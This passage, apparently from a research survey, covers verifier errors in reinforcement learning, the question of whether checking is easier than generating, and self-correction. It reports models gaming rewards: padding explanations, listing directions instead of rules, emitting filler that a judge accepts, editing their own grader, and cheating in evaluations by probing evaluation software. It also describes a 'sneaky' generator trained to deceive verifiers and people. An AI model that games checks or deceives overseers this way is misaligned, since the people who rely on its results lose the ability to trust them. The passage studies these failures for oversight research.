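| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Training against the sufficiency verifier produced clear reward hacking. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the held-out rules while faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model learned to pad its explanations with extra features, because a long list almost always contains the ones that settle the decision and the verifier did not penalise the rest. The average number of citations rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, although the explanations became shorter. The model also padded its answers when trained against the recall verifier, which does not penalise extra features either.

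The outcome verifier provided no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps, because almost every answer stated the right decision and so all the rewards in a group were equal. Faithfulness drifted slightly downwards.

Random misreading by the verifier weakened the training signal. At a rate of 15% per feature, the verifier misread at least one of the ten features in 80% of explanations. The model performed worse after training than before, but it did not learn any particular trick, and the noisy verifier's scores understated its performance.

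The last three flaws in the table did little or no harm. A verifier that lacks a rule gives many wrong scores, but it still mostly ranks better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO learns from comparisons within a group. The judge's early scores looked inflated, so the researchers informally expected hacking, but the model ended up performing about as well as it did with exact training. They audited the judge after training and found that it was pessimistic but ranked explanations fairly reliably. This is consistent with the result, but they did not know it in advance.

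Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the loss of faithfulness, compared with exact training, as

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which a group's rewards differ. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the predicted damage is 0.22 for an optimistic verifier and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. An optimistic verifier can reward a bad habit, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes good answers.

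The size of the damage did not replicate when the team repeated the experiment with different software, several training set-ups and a second model. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten repeat runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. The loss was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Numerical precision, the number of trained parameters and longer training did not explain the gap. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of selection error, but both values of β were much smaller. On 14 real access policies, the task was too easy for training to reveal any damage.

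The audit also requires examples of known quality. A program can generate them for access rules, but people would have to rank examples of essays or medical advice.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for reward hacking. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers that it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Correctness falls whenever

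p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

For example, suppose that during training the share of answers the verifier accepts rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 50%. Measured reward then rises by 20 points, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 42% to 40%.

Whether q grows depends on how an update affects different kinds of answer. Let g, h and n be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. Then q grows exactly when

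(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0

The second term is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly when they are more common. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. For instance, learning to write programs that run without crashing might favour crude shortcuts more than sound solutions.

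Moya and colleagues also prove that the record of a training run is not enough, in general, to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Two tasks can have the same questions and the same verifier, yet all accepted answers are correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verdicts are identical, so the answers, updates and reward curves follow the same distribution. No monitor that relies on this record alone can tell the two tasks apart, and no correction based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers. The proof covers every notion of correctness compatible with the verdicts. It does not rule out a monitor that uses knowledge of the task, such as a reviewer who recognises a program with hard-coded outputs.

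Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers to see whether they are actually correct. A correction that only makes the audited errors less likely might also suppress similar correct answers, so the team removes the part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate. Any probability the correction takes from accepted errors then goes to accepted correct answers. This guarantee holds if the audits cover all the accepted errors that the model produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward.

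One test of the correction used a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. The hint made hacking unusually easy, and auditing a quarter of accepted answers would be expensive on a task where only people can judge correctness.

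### Rewards that teach a model to bluff

Sometimes a verifier can check one verdict but not its opposite. A test can confirm that a program is buggy if the model supplies an input that makes it fail, but passing tests do not prove that a program is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models with a reward that pays b for answering "correct", without a check, and r for "buggy" with a working counterexample. If a model's counterexamples work with probability p, then on a buggy program the honest answer pays better on average only when

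pr / b > 1

One model started with p = 0.735. If both answers earned the same reward, training would push it towards calling buggy programs correct, even though most of its counterexamples worked. A run that starts slightly below the threshold can recover if the model gets better at finding counterexamples before it stops attempting them. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Rewarding counterexamples too heavily caused the opposite problem. When pr/b was 3, two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs.

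### How much error can training tolerate?

Estimates of how much random verifier errors harm training differ widely. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP programming problems and sometimes reversed all the verdicts in a group. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached with correct verdicts. However, the uncertainty is larger than one point, and at 20% the true loss could be as much as 2.9 points.

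Noise that reverses every verdict in a group is relatively mild. It reverses every advantage, so if it happens with probability e, the average update is (1 − 2e) times the correct one. At 20%, that leaves 60% of the signal. Errors that affect answers one at a time also scramble the ranking within a group. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of answers individually gave a final score of 86.3%, compared with 88.3% when the same share of whole groups was reversed.

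Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, are less optimistic. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, reversed verdicts one at a time, and varied the number of answers per problem. More answers helped at every error rate but did not close the gap to a perfect verifier. With the larger model, though, training on 64 answers per problem with 30% errors beat training on 4 answers with no errors, so extra computation can make up for noise when the comparison is with a very small budget.

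Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that wrong rejections do more harm than wrong acceptances, whereas *Rate or Fate?* reports that wrong acceptances are often worse. Their fitted equations do not resolve this disagreement. For the larger model, the equation predicts a gain of 8 to 9 points over a perfect verifier from either accepting 30% of wrong answers or rejecting 27% of correct ones. For the smaller model, the equation for final accuracy predicts that wrong acceptances do more harm. Each setting was run only once, so these differences may be due to chance.

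The effect of verifier errors also depends on the optimiser. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments without GRPO's clipping in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Arunkumar and colleagues saw a large effect from gradient clipping, a different safeguard that caps the size of each update. Without it, faithfulness collapsed to 0.083 in training with 15% misreading.

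Error type still explains the sharpest contrast, which is between the results of Plesner and colleagues and those of Egashira and colleagues. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors each time a problem came up, so the model could not learn them, while Egashira and colleagues used errors that a model could trigger at will. Plesner and colleagues also trained against real language-model judges, whose errors are not purely random. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best score was 87.1%, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4% and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising.

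Some systematic errors are harmless because they are hard to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on MBPP's original tests, which accept some wrong programs, and compared them with models trained on a much larger set of tests. The weak tests inflated measured reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. Yet on new problems, the models trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

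The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. This is plausibly because each gap in the tests was specific to one problem, so there was no general trick to learn. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and larger models might find more to exploit.

### Better scores from random rewards

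According to Gupta and Joshi, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, although J is zero for such rewards and a model should learn nothing from them. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

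Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. GRPO's clipping limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tended to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to work well on mathematics.

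*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead suspects that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, Qwen could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that random rewards activate memorised answers, and traces the effect to particular layers.

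*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, that the resulting bias is too small to teach the model anything, and that strong models outside the Qwen family can gain too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also suggests that what a model learned beforehand matters. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics, and after further mathematical training, Llama responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does.

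These explanations may all be partly right, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. In any case, a higher score after training does not show that the verifier supplied useful information, but a comparison run with random rewards can test whether it did.

### Hacking by reasoning models and agents

Reward hacking also occurs in much stronger models. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required finding a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". GPT-5 and Olmo3, both trained with RLVR, often just listed each train's direction, which passed a checker that tested only whether the directions were right. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74% of hard puzzles.

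GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, all trained without RLVR, did not take the shortcut. They also differ from the RLVR-trained models in many other ways, so the comparison alone does not prove that RLVR was the cause. A controlled training run gives more direct evidence. Measured reward and true reward began to separate after about 250 steps, but they stayed close when a stricter checker also required the answer to hold for equivalent versions of the puzzle.

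A language-model judge can fail more completely. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's answers eventually consisted of the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. When a model can edit the program that grades it, it may learn to do that instead of solving the problems it is given. One small model edited its grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems.

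Agents vary widely in how often they exploit such weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report rates from 0% to 22.3% across 13 leading models using software tools. In their work, stricter grading programs cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Some models searched the internet for solutions or probed the evaluation software for the answer. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspect training methods. When users challenged the models, fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong.

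## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

A verifier is most useful when judging an answer takes less skill or effort than writing one. People often treat this as a general rule, but it combines three different claims:

- **Some problems have short certificates.** A certificate is a piece of evidence, such as a completed Sudoku grid, that a computer can check quickly even when finding it takes very long.
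- **People often judge better than they produce.** Most readers can recognise a good novel, but few could write one.
- **A particular language model judges better than it generates.** Its verdicts are good enough to improve the answers it submits.

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses factoring as an example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody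 has proved it.

None of these claims implies the next. A certificate that a computer checks instantly may be impractical for a person to check, since multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes about a million single-digit multiplications. A model may also lack a checking skill that people have, for instance because it has read many solutions to a kind of problem but few examples of anyone checking them.

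### How much a model's verdicts improve its answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the third claim into something measurable. A generator f writes answers, a verifier g scores them, and the scores determine how much weight each answer gets. The generation–verification gap is the resulting change in average accuracy J:

gap(f, g) = J(f, reweighted by g) − J(f)

The simplest reweighting keeps only the answers that pass a threshold. When the same model generates and verifies the answers (f = g), the gap measures how much self-verification helps. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so the team also defined a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible and averages the results over all questions.

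Suppose a verifier accepts 75% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. The table shows its effect on two questions, one that the generator answers correctly 40% of the time and one that it answers correctly 90% of the time.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 40% | 90% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 50% | 93.1% |
| Gap | 10 points | 3.1 points |
| Relative gap | 17% | 31% |

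On a single question, the gap is positive whenever the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. On the second question, filtering helps even though only 72.5% of the verdicts are correct, compared with 90% of the answers. A positive gap therefore shows that the verdicts are useful, but not that checking is easier for the model than answering.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have had no training after pretraining, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. One judging method used the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct". Another had the model reason in writing before giving a score or a yes/no verdict, and a third ran a knockout tournament between answers. The study limited responses to 512 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models write.

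With nearly all the methods, the smallest models gained nothing on the GSM8K and MATH problems, although they solved some of them. The choice of method still mattered, since the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 3.4 points in one comparison that used the probability of "Correct" and a well-chosen threshold. Medium-sized and large models always gained when they used written reasoning to score answers. With this method, the relative gap rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

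The team also paired different models as generator and verifier. A stronger verifier increased the gap, while a stronger generator reduced it because its mistakes were harder to detect.

### Tasks with no gap, and repeated rounds

A Sudoku solution is easy to check, because a checker only has to confirm that no number repeats in a row, column or block. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 puzzles with a 4-by-4 grid and found that most could not take advantage of this. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. The researchers suspect that during pretraining most models had seen mathematical solutions being checked, but not Sudoku grids.

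On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, even the largest Qwen-2 model gained less than one point from checking its own answers, although it answered 41% of the questions correctly. The proposed explanation is that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little.

Where there is a gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them, the model can train on the answers it accepts and repeat the process. In one experiment on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose when the models drew a few samples per problem but fell when they drew many, possibly because the models could not recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

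The gap might disappear because the verifier repeats its earlier verdicts. In a simplified calculation, if the verifier in the example above made fresh random errors each time, three rounds would raise accuracy on the first question from 40% to 50%, then 60%, then 69%. If it instead always gave the same answer the same verdict, every answer that passed the first round would pass again, and the second round would not improve accuracy. Real models fall between these cases, and their verdicts also change as they train.

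Accuracy after training can also overstate self-improvement. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap because fine-tuning taught them to put their answers in the required format.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a gap on factual questions under certain conditions, although the earlier trivia result suggests there is none. They taught eight open models 25 invented facts in each of six categories, for example that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". The models trained on ten differently worded statements of each fact but never saw the test questions, which asked either for the answer or whether a proposed answer was right.

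All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in one small model. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, their recall of the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more gradually.

When the researchers changed the answer in the training statements, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Nothing in the new data marked the old answer as wrong. The same could happen with real news, which often reports a change without explicitly stating that the earlier fact no longer holds.

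To see whether commercial models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues asked them about stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The web covers these three kinds of facts to very different degrees. The models could neither recall nor verify facts with too little coverage, could verify but often not recall facts with somewhat more, and could do both with enough coverage. They could not both recall and verify lottery numbers for any year.

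For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose the model is given two scores for a game, one right and one wrong. If it judges each separately and its errors are independent, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

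The raw percentages favour verification because guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right but almost none of the scores. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, the model still does better at verification (0.68) than at recall (0.50).

But being able to reject one wrong score is not enough to find the right one. If 1,000 final scores were plausible and the model accepted 12% of the wrong ones, it would accept about 120 wrong scores. The two studies also tested different kinds of wrong answers, which helps reconcile their results. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, so the wrong ones were those it already found plausible.

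### The argument for human oversight

The question matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems that outperform them. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, argued that this is possible as long as evaluation is easier than generation. He led alignment research at OpenAI at the time. His argument has four steps:

1. If evaluating work is easier than doing it, a person with an AI assistant can judge the work of an AI system that is about as capable as the assisted person.
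2. Those judgements can serve as training rewards on tasks that the person could not do alone.
3. The trained systems can then help people to evaluate still harder work, an approach called recursive reward modelling.
4. The process does not have to continue indefinitely. It only has to produce systems that can do most alignment research, with people checking the results.

Leike supports the first step with examples from spectator sports, consumer products, employee appraisals and problems in NP. His most relevant example is peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and four reviews take about 12. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions.

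That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the committees would agree 62.5% of the time if each accepted a random quarter of the papers. Agreement also shows only that the reviewers share a standard, and they can still miss the same flaws.

Leike himself names exceptions to the claim that checking is easier. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He also warns that evaluation may be much harder when someone has designed the work to deceive, or when it is too dangerous to run a program to see what it does. In that case, he says, rewriting the code could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

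### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people think checking an answer is easier than producing it because they generalize from NP. NP by definition contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he argues that the intuition rests on a selected set of problems and doesn't hold in general.

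Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

Several readers replied that a supervisor does not have to judge every program. A program with no loops or recursion obviously stops, and the supervisor can reject anything less clear. The supervisor can also require a proof along with the program. For example, a product of two primes is easy to create but hard to recognise, unless its creator also provides the primes, which makes it easy to check.

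Wentworth replied that sending back unclear cases does not help against an adversary who looks for work that only seems clear. He also disputed the everyday examples, arguing that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure.

The reply on software was that a defender has to search the whole program, because an attacker can hide a single flaw anywhere in it. A second AI system can do that search, and once it points to a flaw, a person can usually confirm it. But another reader noted that confirming one flaw doesn't show that no others remain. If a program has ten flaws and a critic finds each with 90% probability, independently of the others, it has a 35% chance of finding all ten.

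It is hard to tell whether such failures are common by looking for examples. Wentworth says that people would not notice successful deceptions, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare. His critic suggests looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as when someone demonstrates an attack on a program that reviewers had approved. The critic had looked at entries from a contest for deliberately deceptive code and found them easy to recognise once someone explained the trick.

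The objection shows that checking an answer is not always easier than producing it, but oversight can work with a narrower rule. Supervisors need to be able to demand work whose important properties have certificates, meaning evidence they can readily check, and to reject other work without losing too much. For example, an input that makes a program fail is a certificate that the program has a bug, but there is usually no certificate that a research plan will make AI safer.

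### Which tasks are easy to check?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei also treats the difference in difficulty between checking and solving as a property of the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but testing whether it is healthy would take years.

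Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key does this for mathematics problems and a good set of tests does it for programs, but someone has to write them first.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easily someone can check the solutions. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- People agree on what counts as a good solution.
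- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The verdict closely tracks true quality.
- Solutions can be ranked by quality, beyond a simple pass or fail.

He predicts that AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. One such problem is fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, which Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by proposing many solutions and keeping the better ones.

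The "law" is a rule of thumb, since Wei does not measure either quantity. He cites AI's success in solving most benchmarks, but he also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Factoring a 2,000-digit number has the first four properties and remains out of reach. It lacks the fifth, because checking a wrong factor does not show how close it is to a correct one. It is also unclear whether factoring counts as "solvable" in Wei's sense, and nobody may know in advance whether an open problem does.

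### Helping people to check

Leike's argument depends on AI assistance making people better judges. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a large codebase written by a model. A person would struggle to find the bugs in it, but could more easily decide whether a bug flagged by another model is real.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model to write critiques of code, partly on programs that contractors had inserted bugs into. The critic caught more bugs than people paid to review code. For naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

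The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but made fewer false reports. This fits Leike's division of labour, in which the model searches and the person confirms, but it doesn't show that people can catch what the critic misses.

Another approach is to train the generator to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained a much stronger generator to write solutions the verifier would accept, rewarding correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

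Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time, who took no part in the training, also got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. A generator that learns to deceive a weak verifier can therefore deceive people too.

The helpful generator, trained to write solutions that are easier to check, gained only about half as much accuracy as a generator trained purely for correct answers. The solutions from that second generator, however, became harder for people to follow. The method also relied on an answer key, which would not be available for the tasks where oversight is hardest. Formal proof takes checkability further by requiring solutions that a program can check line by line.

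### Judging research proposals

Alignment research is the task Leike most wants people to be able to evaluate, and much of it has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

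Agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion. It rose to 68% for revised judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident. The team then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of these pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

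Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at software and other agentic tasks.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

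The team still thinks future models could close the gap with human researchers. Progress will be hard to measure with so few pairs, since a difference of a few points between two models could be due to chance.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may themselves be wrong about which proposals would succeed. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. *TastyBench* avoids human ratings by asking models which papers will gather citations faster. Models did badly on this task too, but the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

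By January 2026, Leike was working at Anthropic and had become more optimistic about alignment overall. But he reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear measures of success, despite working on them for much of 2025. He suggested ways to compensate for poor research judgement, such as having models try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones.

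A reader objected that closely related models may share subtle errors of judgement, leaving no independent check. Such judgements are also spread throughout research, including in decisions about what to plot and which patterns to report, so they are hard to isolate for review. Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to about two independent ones, which suggests that the concern about shared errors is realistic.

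*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Anthropic chose an easier kind for the automated researchers it described in August 2026. Each one tried to reduce a single known failure, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small model, and benchmarks measured whether the fix worked. The automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and repeated these steps many times. But this only works for failures that researchers already know how to measure, and a fix can score well by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark.

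## Can one model both solve and check?

A developer who uses the same model as generator and verifier has only one model to train and run. The simplest method is to ask the model to review its own answer and correct any mistakes. When researchers tested this in 2023 without giving the model outside help, its answers usually got worse.

### Asking a model to correct itself

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again using the review. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who tested answer matchers.) After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama 2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. On CommonSenseQA's five-option questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Other wordings of the review prompt changed the size of the drop, but accuracy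 still fell.

Earlier papers had reported large gains from similar prompts. In two of them, the experiment's software used the correct answers to decide when to stop. It stopped as soon as the model was right, so a revision could never spoil a correct answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7% this way, but random guessing would have raised it to 87.9%. If the model had replaced each wrong answer with a random choice among the options it had not yet tried, up to twice, it would have corrected half of its mistakes.

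Huang and colleagues also found two unfair comparisons. On a writing task, the review prompt had described the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When the first prompt included the full requirements, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Another method, in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers, reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

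Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles that a program can check exactly, using 100 puzzles of each type. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again if it judged the solution wrong, for up to 15 rounds. In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the task is to find a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given way. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the words disguised.

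| Puzzle | Single answer | GPT-4 checks its own answers | A program checks the answers | Correct solutions that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost all of its correct solutions and was left with a worse one when the rounds ran out. Checking itself did help on Blocksworld, where it rejected few correct solutions. Graph colouring is a standard example of a problem in NP, so checking a colouring is another task that is trivial for a computer but was very hard for a language model.

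With the program as verifier, the feedback GPT-4 received about its failures mattered surprisingly little. Even when each try used only the original prompt, with no record of earlier attempts, it solved 40% of the colouring puzzles and 68% of the Blocksworld ones within 15 tries. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from making many guesses and having a sound verifier. Blocksworld was a partial exception, where accuracy rose from 60% to 87% when the program also named the first faulty move.

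These experiments used models from 2023. Models trained with reinforcement learning now check their work without being prompted, as R1-Zero learned to do. But Chen and colleagues cite later analyses in which most of this apparent checking had little effect on the final answer.

### When revision helps

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on three rates. Let p be the model's initial accuracy, r the share of its wrong answers that it repairs, and d the share of its right answers that it damages. After one round, accuracy is

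p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

This is higher than p only if

(1 − p)r > pd

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, measured how Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answers to 500 MATH problems when asked to correct any errors. Its initial accuracy was 52.6%. It corrected 9.7% of its wrong answers but made 30.0% of its right answers wrong. The corrections added 4.6 points (0.474 × 0.097) and the new errors removed 15.8 points (0.526 × 0.300), so accuracy fell to 41.4%. At the same correction rate, revision would have raised accuracy only if the model had made less than 8.7% of its right answers wrong.

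When a model revises its own answers, a stronger model has fewer mistakes to repair and more right answers to spoil. Suppose revision corrects 20% of wrong answers (the repair rate, r) and spoils 5% of right ones (the damage rate, d). A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 5 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. The break-even accuracy is r / (r + d), or 80% here. If an answer key stops the loop as soon as an answer is right, d is zero and revision can't lower accuracy.

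### Training a model to revise

Kumar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, first tried to teach revision by fine-tuning the model on its own wrong answers paired with correct ones. After this training, the model's second attempts were only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than its first, a gain of nine problems out of 500. When they added examples in which both attempts were correct, the trained model no longer corrected any wrong answers or made any correct ones wrong.

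They found two causes. The first is that the training examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. The second is that a model can do well in training without learning to revise, by writing the best first answer it can and then leaving it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt led to the same behavior.

Their method, SCoRe, makes that habit less rewarding in two stages:

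1. The model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore keeps making mistakes that it can learn to repair.
2. The model earns rewards for both answers, and the second one also gets a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With α = 2, the second attempt earns a reward of 3 if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right one, 0 if it is still wrong and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If the first attempt also got credit for the bonus, failing and then succeeding would earn 3 in total, compared with 2 for being right twice, so training could favor wrong first attempts. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that this happened.

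The table shows the results on the 500 MATH problems. The middle columns give shares of all problems, so they correspond to (1 − p)r and pd.

| Method | First attempt | Repaired | Damaged | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | 52.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 54.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

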